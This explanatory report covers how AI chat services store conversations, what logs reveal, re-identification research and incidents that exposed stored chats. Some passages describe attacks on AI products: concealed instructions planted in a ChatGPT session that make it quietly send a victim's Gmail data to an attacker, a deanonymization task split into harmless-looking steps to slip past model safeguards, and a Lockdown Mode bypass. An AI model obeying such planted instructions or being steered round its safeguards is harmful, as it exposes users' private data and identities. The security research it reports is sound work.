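# Stored AI conversations as a privacy and security risk

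## What is stored when someone talks to an AI system?

Chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on computers that their makers own or rent, so every question a person types goes to a company, which usually keeps both the question and the answer. Hundreds of millions of people use these services to draft letters, fix software, make sense of a diagnosis or think through a divorce. A few firms therefore hold a large body of candid text, sorted by account and easy to search, that thieves, litigants, police and advertisers all have reasons to want.

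In this report, the *provider* is the company that runs the AI service and holds the records. A *conversation log* is the stored text of one exchange, along with its time, account and technical data. A *conversation history* is all the logs tied to one account. The *retention period* is how long a provider keeps data before deleting it.

One message can leave copies with several companies, and each copy has its own retention rules.

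### The path of a message

Suppose a nurse pastes a disciplinary letter from her hospital into a chatbot and asks whether she should appeal. Most of this may be stored somewhere other than her computer. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, files she uploads through ChatGPT's Mac app, including screenshots taken inside a chat, go to cloud storage under her account.

Her device also sends data she didn't type. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists her internet address, browser type and settings, the time of each request and device identifiers. For phones, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of 25 general chatbot platforms, found that the web pages of 13 sent the title of the user's conversation to an outside tracking company.

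Where the nurse's letter goes next depends on which app she opened. Many chatbots with their own name and logo are wrapper apps, which pass users' messages to another company's model and often keep their own copy. If she used one, her letter goes first to the app developer's servers, and the developer decides what to store and for how long. The app then sends the letter to the model's provider through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) excludes content that OpenAI handles for such business customers. OpenAI's contract with the developer governs that content instead. The nurse typically has no account with the provider, so she can't view or delete her chats there. She depends on the app's developer to remove both copies.

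Gemini users can build and share small apps with a tool called Canvas. Google warns that the app's creator can see whatever other people enter and can save it anywhere.

The provider stores the message in a conversation log, which contains more than the chat list shows. For Gemini, Google also collects summaries of chats and the model's "thinking steps", the intermediate text it generates before its answer. Google also records an approximate location, which covers more than three square kilometres and at least 1,000 users.

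ChatGPT can save uploaded files, such as the attached letter, to a separate store called Library, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that deleting the chat does not delete a file saved there. OpenAI also explains that deleting the file does not remove the passages ChatGPT pulled into the conversation, which remain for as long as the conversation does. Connectors let an AI system read or act in another service, such as an email account. If the nurse lets ChatGPT search her email for earlier warnings, the material it used also stays with the chat. Disconnecting the email account stops future access but removes nothing from old conversations, according to OpenAI.

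Some data is stored only briefly. OpenAI's programming interface can keep encrypted intermediate calculations on the machines that ran the model to avoid processing the same text twice. OpenAI says it keeps these for at most 24 hours.

Safety checks create additional copies of conversations, which the user does not see. By default, OpenAI keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs of traffic through its programming interface. These can contain prompts, replies and the verdicts of its automatic classifiers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation as breaking the usage rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* A harmless conversation that the software flags by mistake can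 be kept for just as long.

Google sends some Gemini chats to human reviewers, including staff of outside contractors, after disconnecting the chats from the user's account. It keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years. OpenAI lists outside recipients that provide hosting, cloud services, customer service, safety support and web analytics. It says these firms act on its instructions, so OpenAI formally remains in charge of the data, though the data may be stored on another firm's machines. Search and shopping partners, however, handle the data they receive under their own terms.

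Backups come last. When someone deletes a Library file from a business workspace, OpenAI may hold a backup for up to 30 more days.

Users can also create a long-lived copy unintentionally by rating an answer. Anthropic stores the data attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. When Gemini users submit feedback, Google also receives their last 24 hours of chats, even if they have turned off chat saving, and may keep this material for up to three years. A crash can also create a copy. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists whatever content the user had provided when the error occurred among the data in error reports.

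### What deletion removes

When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from their screen immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already separated from the user's account and anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. Archiving a chat also removes it from the main list, but does not shorten how long OpenAI keeps it.

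The main periods for consumer accounts in 2026, from the three providers' own pages, are these:

| Service | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary chats | Copies that can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified chats; security and legal exceptions |
| Claude | No fixed limit; the user can delete at any time | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (period stated for business accounts) | Flagged chats, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years; feedback, 5 years |
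| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Google's general deletion schedule | 72 hours | Chats seen by human reviewers and feedback, up to 3 years |

A "temporary" conversation therefore doesn't appear in the history, but these three companies still keep it for a short time. Google keeps it for 72 hours, partly to answer follow-up questions and partly in case of a system failure. OpenAI says it keeps a copy for safety reasons. It also says that saving a temporary ChatGPT conversation turns it into an ordinary one and may add its files to Library.

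Companion apps, which offer conversation with an invented character, can be vaguer about how long they keep data. ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy*, an entry from a service that monitors companies' terms, reports that Character.AI's privacy policy states no maximum retention period. The company also reserves the right to keep a user's public characters after the user deletes their account. In the policy wording that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company advises creators to leave information about themselves out of such characters.

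Deleting a chat may also leave behind what the system has already learned from it. Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI system carries from one conversation into later ones. In ChatGPT, a background process compiles this information from many chats into a separate profile (OpenAI, *Dreaming*). Of the memory entries examined in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), ChatGPT had created over 95% without an explicit request from the user.

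*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) is the best outside test of deletion so far. In June and July 2026, the researchers opened accounts for invented people at ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. They gave each account unusual personal details, so that a correct answer later was unlikely to be a lucky guess, and then questioned the systems. On average, the memory that users could inspect held about 20% fewer details than the systems had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, the leakage fell substantially, but all five systems still revealed some information.

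This is good evidence that pressing delete does not immediately remove everything, but weaker evidence about why. An outside test cannot show where the remaining details were stored, and some may still have been within a deletion period of up to 30 days.

### Consumer, business and programming-interface accounts

The terms are somewhat different when an employer pays for the account. OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data by default, and it tells those customers that they own their inputs and outputs (OpenAI, 2026). Google promises organisations that use Gemini through Workspace, its package of office software, that without their permission it will not use their content to train models for use outside the organisation or show it to human reviewers (Google, 2026). People with consumer accounts who don't want their conversations used for training often have to find a setting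 and switch it off.

Business accounts don't necessarily store less than consumer accounts. OpenAI keeps chats from ChatGPT's business plans indefinitely by default, according to its *Data governance and compliance* (2025). Enterprise customers can shorten this period to as little as 90 days. Google Workspace administrators can have Gemini app conversations deleted after 3, 18 or 36 months, and the default is 18 months, as it is for consumers. They can also keep conversations from the Gemini panel in Gmail and Docs forever and stop employees from deleting them.

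The main difference with a work account is who controls it. OpenAI warns that the administrators of an Enterprise or business account may be able to read its content. But in ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller teams, each person has a separate history that colleagues do not automatically see, and usage statistics do not give administrators access to it, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. Still, the nurse would be unwise to ask about her appeal from an account that the hospital provides, because the other side of the dispute may control the record.

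The usual storage period for software developers who use the programming interface is 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets that as the limit for prompts and replies, with exceptions for misuse, legal duties and services whose storage the customer controls. At OpenAI, the period depends on which features the developer chooses. OpenAI keeps an abuse monitoring log of a plain request for up to 30 days. Another commonly used feature also stores the response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. If the developer has OpenAI hold whole conversations so the app can resume them later, OpenAI keeps them until someone deletes them. Two wrapper apps built on the same model can therefore leave very different records at the same provider, and their users can't easily tell.

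Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for customers with such a contract (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Anthropic argues that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one works. When a customer reaches these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored data stays with the cloud company.

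### De-identified copies

Several of the exceptions above depend on de-identification, which means removing names and other direct identifiers from a record. For a conversation log, the basic step is to unlink it from the user's account, so that it is no longer labeled with their name, email address or account number. A contractor who then reads the log can't tell from its label who the user is.

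Cutting the link does not change the text, so the nurse's letter still names her, her ward and her manager. Even if the provider also removes those names, a rare job, a small town and a particular date may together be enough for re-identification, which means working out whose record it is without the identifiers. OpenAI promises not to attempt this with de-identified data unless the law requires it, but says it may share such data with third parties. The promise covers only OpenAI's own conduct, and what the recipients may do depends on their agreements.

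De-identification, which hides a user's name from reviewers, can also leave her unable to delete the copy they see. When a user clears her history, Google keeps the chats that have been reviewed because, it says, they are no longer connected to her account. Anthropic can keep de-identified chats from users who allow training in its training systems for up to five years.

### How a conversation history differs from a search history

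One difference between chatbot conversations and the search histories people have left with Google and others for decades is length. The nurse might have typed five words into a search engine, such as "appeal written warning nurse deadline". She gave the chatbot the letter itself, her version of events and perhaps a few lines about a colleague who had done the same thing without punishment.

She also gave her reasons, because a chatbot gives better advice to someone who explains. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reviews research on why people disclose so much. The causes include the convenience of pasting in long documents, a sense of anonymity, and replies that seem empathetic and free of judgement. In the paper's own experiment, ten computer science students worked through tasks such as drafting emails and summarising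 text on a simulated ChatGPT. When no panel warned them about sensitive details, they concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. The experiment was small and used invented data, so it cannot show how common this is, but the students had more technical training than most users.

The two kinds of record are also starting to merge. Google lists a user's Search and YouTube history among the information Gemini may collect when it works with those services.

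Finally, a conversation log contains the chatbot's replies. Unlike search results, which link to pages written for a general audience, these replies can be about the user. A chatbot may restate her facts more clearly than she did, judge how strong her case is, or suggest that her sleeplessness sounds like depression. The log stores these conclusions alongside her own words, even though she never typed them and some may be wrong.

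## What do conversation histories reveal about people and companies?

Providers don't let outsiders read the conversations they store, so independent researchers have had to find them elsewhere. Some have gathered conversations that users made public, and others have asked people to donate their whole chat history. Neither kind of sample represents all users.

### Conversations shared by link

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation, and many of these links ended up in search engines and web archives. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) analysed 100,342 such conversations collected in August 2025: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Copilot.

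The researchers kept only what users had typed. Their software first found data with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced it with placeholders. On their own computer, the researchers then used a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, to sort any personal data in each conversation into categories and rate the risk. The rating depended on how sensitive the data was, how directly it identified someone and whether the actual value appeared in the text.

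This process found 9,623 disclosures in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1% of the total. The main categories were these:

| Kind of data | Disclosures | Per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3,485 | 34.7 |
| Personal profile (name, family, job) | 2,217 | 22.1 |
| Government or account identifiers | 1,030 | 10.3 |
| Contact details | 829 | 8.3 |
| Financial data | 447 | 4.5 |
| Health data | 327 | 3.3 |
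| Passwords, keys and access tokens | 250 | 2.5 |

The model rated about three quarters of the disclosures as low risk, typically details that don't identify anyone on their own. It rated 23% as high or critical risk. Critical cases included working credentials, health records of identifiable people, and data about children.

Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations by hand, and their results suggest that the table overstates location data and understates profile data. The model reported location data in 24 of the 200, about twice as often as the experts, because it flagged city names that they considered harmless. It also missed many job titles and employers. The experts found personal data in 31 of the 117 conversations where the model found none. If the model missed personal data at the same rate across the whole collection, nearly a third of the conversations would contain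 a disclosure. This is only a rough indication that 8.1% is too low, because the researchers picked the 200 to include conversations both with and without disclosures.

The bigger problem is the sample, because people who create a public link have usually decided that the conversation is fit for someone else to read. Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound for private conversations. That is plausible, especially for health, but this sample isn't enough to confirm it. The rates also varied widely by service, with disclosures in 37% of Copilot conversations, 10% of Gemini conversations and 7% of ChatGPT conversations, so the overall figure depends heavily on which links the researchers happened to find.

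Long conversations revealed more. About 2% of the conversations were so long that the researchers had to split them for the model, and a fifth of these contained a disclosure. In that fifth, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. People may relax as a conversation goes on, or, as the researchers point out, they may give the background early and the specific details when the task needs them.

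### Donated histories

Donated histories include conversations that people would never publish. Zaman and Hoque, whose work on ChatGPT's memory was discussed earlier, also examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, dating up to February 2026. Even after software had replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels, 21.31% of the conversations contained personal health data, and 3.62% posed a high to extreme privacy risk.

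Llama 3.3, a Meta language model that the researchers could run offline, rated each conversation from 1 to 5. A conversation scored 4 if it named a particular hospital, clinic or doctor, and 5 if it contained a patient number or a condition that carries stigma, such as HIV, mental illness or drug use.

The 21.31% figure covers much more than diagnoses. Users most commonly disclosed an age, gender or occupation as context for a health question. Diet, exercise, sleep and supplements came next, at about a quarter of the health conversations. Active symptoms made up 16%, and stigmatised conditions about 8%. Patient numbers and similar identifiers appeared in 632 conversations.

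Two of the instructions to the model probably pushed the numbers up. It had to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a woman who asked about her father's tablets without mentioning him would count as the patient. It also had to label each conversation by its riskiest content. The researchers reviewed 200 of the model's ratings and agreed with 94% of them, but they applied the same rules, so the check wouldn't reveal a rule that was too broad.

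*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) looked beyond health, using conversations donated by the same people. Llama detected personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, 12% mood or personality, and 11% location. Only 1.5% concerned the user's age and 0.3% their gender. People mostly reveal themselves through the background to a request, such as the job they are applying for or the argument they want help with. The median user did so within the first 14% of their messages.

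### How small risks add up

A risk of 3.62% per conversation sounds modest, but a conversation history contains many conversations. The median donor had 75. If each one carried the same independent chance of a high-risk health disclosure, the chance of at least one in the history would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0362)^75 ≈ 0.94, or 94%.

The calculation correctly treats 3.62% as a share of all conversations, since Zaman and Hoque count 6,532 high-risk conversations among all 179,057. If the figure had referred only to conversations about health, the risk per conversation would have been about 0.8%, and the chance of at least one high-risk conversation in 75 would have been about 44%.

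The real share of users who make high-risk disclosures is still lower than 94%, because some people make them much more often than others. Someone with a chronic illness may mention it in dozens of conversations, while someone who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets may never mention their health. In an extreme case, a quarter of users could make high-risk disclosures in about 14.5% of their conversations and everyone else in none. The average would still be 3.62% of conversations, but only about 25% of users would have made such a disclosure.

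The chance of a high-risk disclosure also rises steeply with the number of conversations. By the same simple formula, a user with 24 conversations has a 59% chance of at least one such disclosure, and a user with 208 has a chance above 99.9%. A quarter of the donors had 24 or fewer conversations, and a quarter had 208 or more.

Rating errors add up in the same way. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, about half of all 75-conversation histories would contain at least one false alarm. So the 94% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly the risk grows. A thief who obtains one random log will probably find no high-risk health data, but is much more likely to find some in a whole account.

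### Passwords, source code and company secrets

Software developers often paste code into a chatbot to find out why it doesn't work. Sometimes the code still contains a secret key, which works like a password and lets one program use another. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched for such keys in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to publication. Of 82,843 conversations from 2023 and 2024 that contained code, 84 held real keys that the users had supplied. Many of these were repeats, leaving 34 distinct keys.

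That is about one conversation in 1,000. *Chatbot Confessions* reports 250 passwords, keys and tokens, or about one for every 400 shared conversations. Llama put about 8,000 of the private messages that Zaman and Garimella studied in its "account credentials" category. That is 1.87% of the messages with personal information and 0.65% of all the messages. The rate seems to rise as the setting becomes more private, but the three studies counted different things, and Llama's label doesn't prove that a password was real or still worked.

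These are low rates for any one conversation, but a single working key can give access to a customer database. Unlike a diagnosis, a key can be changed if someone notices the leak. The WildChat figures are also old. Many developers now use AI agents, which can run code and open a project's files on their own, so a key may enter the log without anyone pasting it.

Logs can help an attacker even when they contain no keys. The categories in *Chatbot Confessions* include internal server names, file paths and code repository addresses, which together give a partial map of a company's systems.

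Researchers have much less evidence about other company secrets. An outsider who reads a sales forecast or a page of code often can't tell whether it is confidential, and the employee who pasted it may not know either. Security vendors publish estimates based on their customers' traffic. These estimates deserve some caution, because the vendors sell tools to stop employees from pasting such material and their customers aren't a random sample of companies. Academic studies do show that work is a leading subject of personal messages, which can also reveal information about employers. For example, a manager who asks for help with a redundancy letter tells the provider something about the employer.

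### What a model can infer

A history can also reveal facts the user never stated. Zaman and Garimella tested this by removing every message in which Llama had detected users describing their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had the same model guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the model's guesses for a group are correct and when it finds more of the group's members.

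| Trait | The model's F1 score | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model correctly inferred a user's country or gender, the first 5% of the history was typically enough. Some of these inferences were easy, since someone who writes in Portuguese is more likely to live in Brazil than in the other three countries.

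The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model took 165 of 360 women for men, often because they had asked about programming or finance. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It didn't get the age bracket right for any of the 59 users aged 45 or older. Removing self-descriptions therefore left some users exposed and others with a false profile, which can also do harm if a company uses it to decide who sees a job advert or loan offer.

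Search histories sometimes revealed more than conversation histories. For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses of age, education and voting preference, but Google searches were better for gender and income, and YouTube searches were better for religion. Searches contain less explanation than conversations, but they can be very direct.

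Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) describes models trained to sort people into one of three levels for each trait, using 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. The models beat chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in conversations where people discussed relationships or reflected on themselves. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a top accuracy of 61% and better results with longer histories. It also reports that the researchers consider the risk to any one person small but worry more about large-scale manipulation campaigns that use such profiles, where accuracy somewhat better than chance could be enough.

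### Putting a name to a log

Inferring that someone is a young man in Lagos still leaves millions of candidates. Re-identification means finding the specific person. Whether it works on conversations matters to anyone who publishes or shares de-identified logs, and the question has come up in the court dispute over ChatGPT logs.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. An AI system had asked the questions, so the transcripts resemble chatbot conversations, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. The links revealed who had written each work and, in some cases, which author had given the interview. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because Li split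 the task into steps that each looked harmless.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists, all of whom had discussed their past research. They judged that their agent had identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. It gave up or refused on the other 22. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and produced 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. The researchers in each of these studies had no list of the true identities, so they could only judge how well a candidate fitted the transcript. The rate for the selected scientists was much higher, probably because scientists publish detailed accounts of the same projects they describe in interviews, and most other professionals don't.

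Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify users of Hacker News, a discussion site for people in technology. They chose 338 users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that the answers could be checked. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then had the agent search the web for each person. It named 226 of them correctly, or 67%, and got 25 wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but might have needed hours for each person. The researchers acknowledge that these users, who had never tried to hide, were easier to find than most people who use a pseudonym.

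Another of their experiments measured how much easier people become to identify as details about them accumulate. The researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two separate profiles and had a system match them up again. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A list of ten films is fairly distinctive, even though no single film identifies anyone. Details about a person accumulate in a conversation history in the same way, and they are usually more personal than films.

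Direct evidence from ordinary chatbot logs is more limited. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent read 30 ChatGPT conversations after the researchers had masked names, email addresses and file paths. It combined hints from different parts of the text and correctly named one person. The logs came from the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 members, so the result shows that the method can work but is little evidence of how often it would.

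The provider is better placed than an outsider to identify a user because it may already hold that user's earlier conversations under their name. Some privacy services pass prompts to the provider without saying who sent them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text alone would identify the sender. They treated each user's older conversations as known and the newest ones as anonymous. Their software turned every conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looked for the older conversation that most closely matched each new one.

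Researchers linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50–75% of users of AI coding agents, although that group contained only about 30 people. For WildChat users, the figure was at most about 10%. Developers may be easier to match because they return to the same project for months. Tools that rewrote the prompts to disguise the writer's style or remove identifying details made almost no difference.

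Those results allowed for false matches with up to 10% of people the provider had never seen before. Suppose a privacy service has 1,000 customers whom the provider already knows and 10,000 whom it doesn't. At the WildChat rates, the provider could correctly link up to 100 of the known customers, but it might also wrongly link up to 1,000 strangers, and it would need other evidence to tell them apart. A wrong match would do little harm if a company were choosing adverts, but it would be far more serious in a police investigation.

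The newest models can sometimes identify an author from one text alone. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts with no web access and no list of candidates. It identified who wrote 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised them. It also identified the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

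The method works on people whose other writing was probably in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5, a related model, identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it labeled as completely unknown. Chatbot messages also provide less text than a peer review, since the median WildChat conversation contains only 45 words from the user. The nurse with the disciplinary letter is therefore fairly safe from this kind of recognition, unless the training data probably included other writing of hers, such as a popular blog.

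## How have stored conversations been exposed from companies' own systems?

Outsiders have gained access to conversations stored on AI companies' own systems in three main ways. Some companies left a database or file store open to the internet, some chat products had flaws that let one user see another's data, and in a few cases attackers broke in.

News reports tend to call all of these incidents "leaks" or "breaches", whether or not there is evidence that anyone stole conversations. In most published cases, a security researcher found the opening, looked at enough data to confirm the problem and told the company. This shows that a thief could have taken the conversations, but not that one did. Evidence of theft is rarer, and the best of it dates from the second half of 2026.

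### Databases and file stores left open

In a traditional design, an app asks the company's server for data, and the server decides which records to send back. Firebase, a Google service that many developers rent instead of building their own servers, lets an app connect to the database directly, so a set of access rules has to control which records it can reach. A sound rule lets people read only the records under their own account. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), if the developer sets the rules to public, anyone with the project's web address can read, change or delete the data without logging in. Every copy of the app contains that address, so it isn't secret.

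The Turkish developer Codeway made this mistake with Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper app that claims more than 50 million users. Maiberg (2026) reported in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* that an independent researcher who goes by Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Harry extracted and analysed about a million of these messages, from 60,000 users, but anyone could have taken the rest.

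The messages included questions about suicide and how to make drugs. The database held each user's entire conversation history with the app, their settings and their chosen models. It also exposed users of Codeway's other apps. Harry reported the problem to Codeway on 20 January 2026 and says the company fixed it in all its apps within hours.

Codeway's website had advertised "enterprise-grade security", including SSL, which encrypts data as it travels between a phone and a server. SSL prevents an eavesdropper on the same wireless network from reading the data, but it doesn't protect a database whose rules allow public access, because anyone can download the data over an encrypted connection.

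Bondu makes an AI toy that talks with children. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* reports that anyone with a Gmail account could open more than 50,000 chat logs and children's personal details through the company's web portal. A Google login can confirm who a visitor is, but the portal evidently didn't check what that person was allowed to see. Security researchers found the flaw, and Bondu fixed it.

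Companies also keep files in cloud storage folders called buckets. The owner can make a bucket private or public, and a public one may need no login. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an open bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that sells access to many companies' models. It held 17.6 million files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). More than 144,000 of them, under 1%, were chat logs containing personal information, so the total of 22.7 terabytes is a poor guide to how many conversations were at risk. The bucket also held business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed that anyone malicious accessed the bucket.

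Companies can expose copies of conversations that users don't know exist. In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing the text of users' chats and some containing secret keys. Engineers used the database to analyse technical logs, so users could not have learned of it from their chat lists. Wiz said that an intruder could have taken full control of the database, and that its own researchers had only looked at how the data was organised and what it contained. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

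### Flaws in the chat product

A company can secure its database and still show one user's data to another. The best-known early case is a ChatGPT bug in March 2023 that let some users see the titles of strangers' conversations in their chat list.

OpenAI explained the cause a few days later. ChatGPT kept frequently used account data in a fast temporary store called a cache. Its servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection returned answers in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next user's request could pick it up. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but if the leftover answer was the type of data the new request expected, such as a list of chat titles, ChatGPT displayed it. The flaw was in free software that OpenAI used. A change OpenAI made on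 20 March caused many more cancellations than usual.

OpenAI said that the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible to someone else. The bug may have revealed the names, email addresses and last four payment card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Ordinary users, rather than an attacker or a researcher, saw other people's data by accident and reported it.

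The flaw that Check Point, an Israeli security company, reported in September 2026 required a deliberate attack. ChatGPT runs code and carries out tasks in a container, a workspace that should be sealed off from other users' containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that containers could share data through an internal service, which gave separate accounts a hidden way to communicate. An attacker first had to get concealed instructions into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation. According to *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026), ChatGPT could then fetch data from the victim's connected Gmail account and pass it to the attacker's account while the visible answer looked normal.

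Check Point's researchers found only a way that strangers could have read people's email, although TechRadar's headline suggests that they did. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the channel no longer existed when the researchers finished their report, and that OpenAI had retired an internal server involved. This was the second such route that year, after Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a path in March from the same kind of workspace to the public internet.

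The flaw that gave the most direct access to stored conversations came a month later. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains how a team at the security company Parameter created an ordinary-looking shared ChatGPT link that could expose the private chats of anyone who opened it.

Web browsers normally prevent this by keeping sites apart, so that code from one site can't read a page belonging to another. ChatGPT relies on the same separation for its Preview feature, which turns code in a conversation into a small working web page. The preview appears inside ChatGPT, but the browser treats it as a different site. Goyal's team got around the barrier in three steps:

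- The shared conversation also contained a graph, which loaded a mathematics library called MathLive into the main ChatGPT page. MathLive accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking who had sent them.
- The preview sent MathLive a new keyboard design with web content hidden in it. MathLive inserted that content into the main page, where the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT.
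- ChatGPT accepted outside scripts only from a short list of sites. YouTube was on the list, and the team found a YouTube service that would return a script containing text they had supplied.

The team's code then ran with the signed-in visitor's permissions, so it could list their conversations, open one they had never shared and send its contents to an outside server. The first version required the victim to click a Preview button, but a later one ran about 4.5 seconds after the victim opened the link. If a colleague had sent the nurse such a link and she had opened it while signed in, it could have exposed the chat about her disciplinary letter without her typing a password or installing anything.

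Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI confirmed it on 21 October and fixed it on 26 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The team had tested the flaw only on their own accounts, so this too was access by researchers. OpenAI paid them $5,000. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (2026), the programmer Willison called this "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

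Similar problems keep coming back. Until 30 March 2025, attackers could hide working code in images inside shared ChatGPT conversations, as BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG* describes. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported another flaw in the preview feature, since patched, that got past Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits ChatGPT's contact with outside systems to make data theft harder. One likely reason is that chatbots now display strangers' charts, images and small programs on the same site where users keep their private history, and each such feature needs its own barrier.

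### Break-ins and stolen prompts

In September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that the researchers also learned where OpenAI stores its source code and entered an OpenAI discussion forum, all in less than 72 hours. They told OpenAI, which paid them a reward. The case shows that outsiders can reach internal information at a large provider, but CBS News does not report that the researchers reached customers' conversations.

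Proving that criminals take conversations requires a different method, because copying a conversation leaves the original unchanged. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how a team at the security company Dragos sent two million prompts to AI services, each containing bait such as web addresses, passwords and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. The bait existed nowhere else, so if anyone tried one of the keys, the team knew that someone had read the prompt. They could also tell which company had received it and when.

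Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports break-ins at at least three model hosts, companies that run AI models for other businesses. None of the three knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July 2026. In the largest, the attacker copied every request during several periods in late October, including requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. The attacker must therefore have been intercepting prompts as they entered the system.

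At the other two hosts, the stolen material included requests sent under zero data retention. This setting can reduce what a thief finds in storage, but the company still has to receive each prompt to answer it, and an intruder can copy the prompt then.

According to Cornelißen, attackers then used the stolen keys to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems, listing stored files, searching for more secrets and trying to create new user accounts. They tested some keys within hours of the original prompt.

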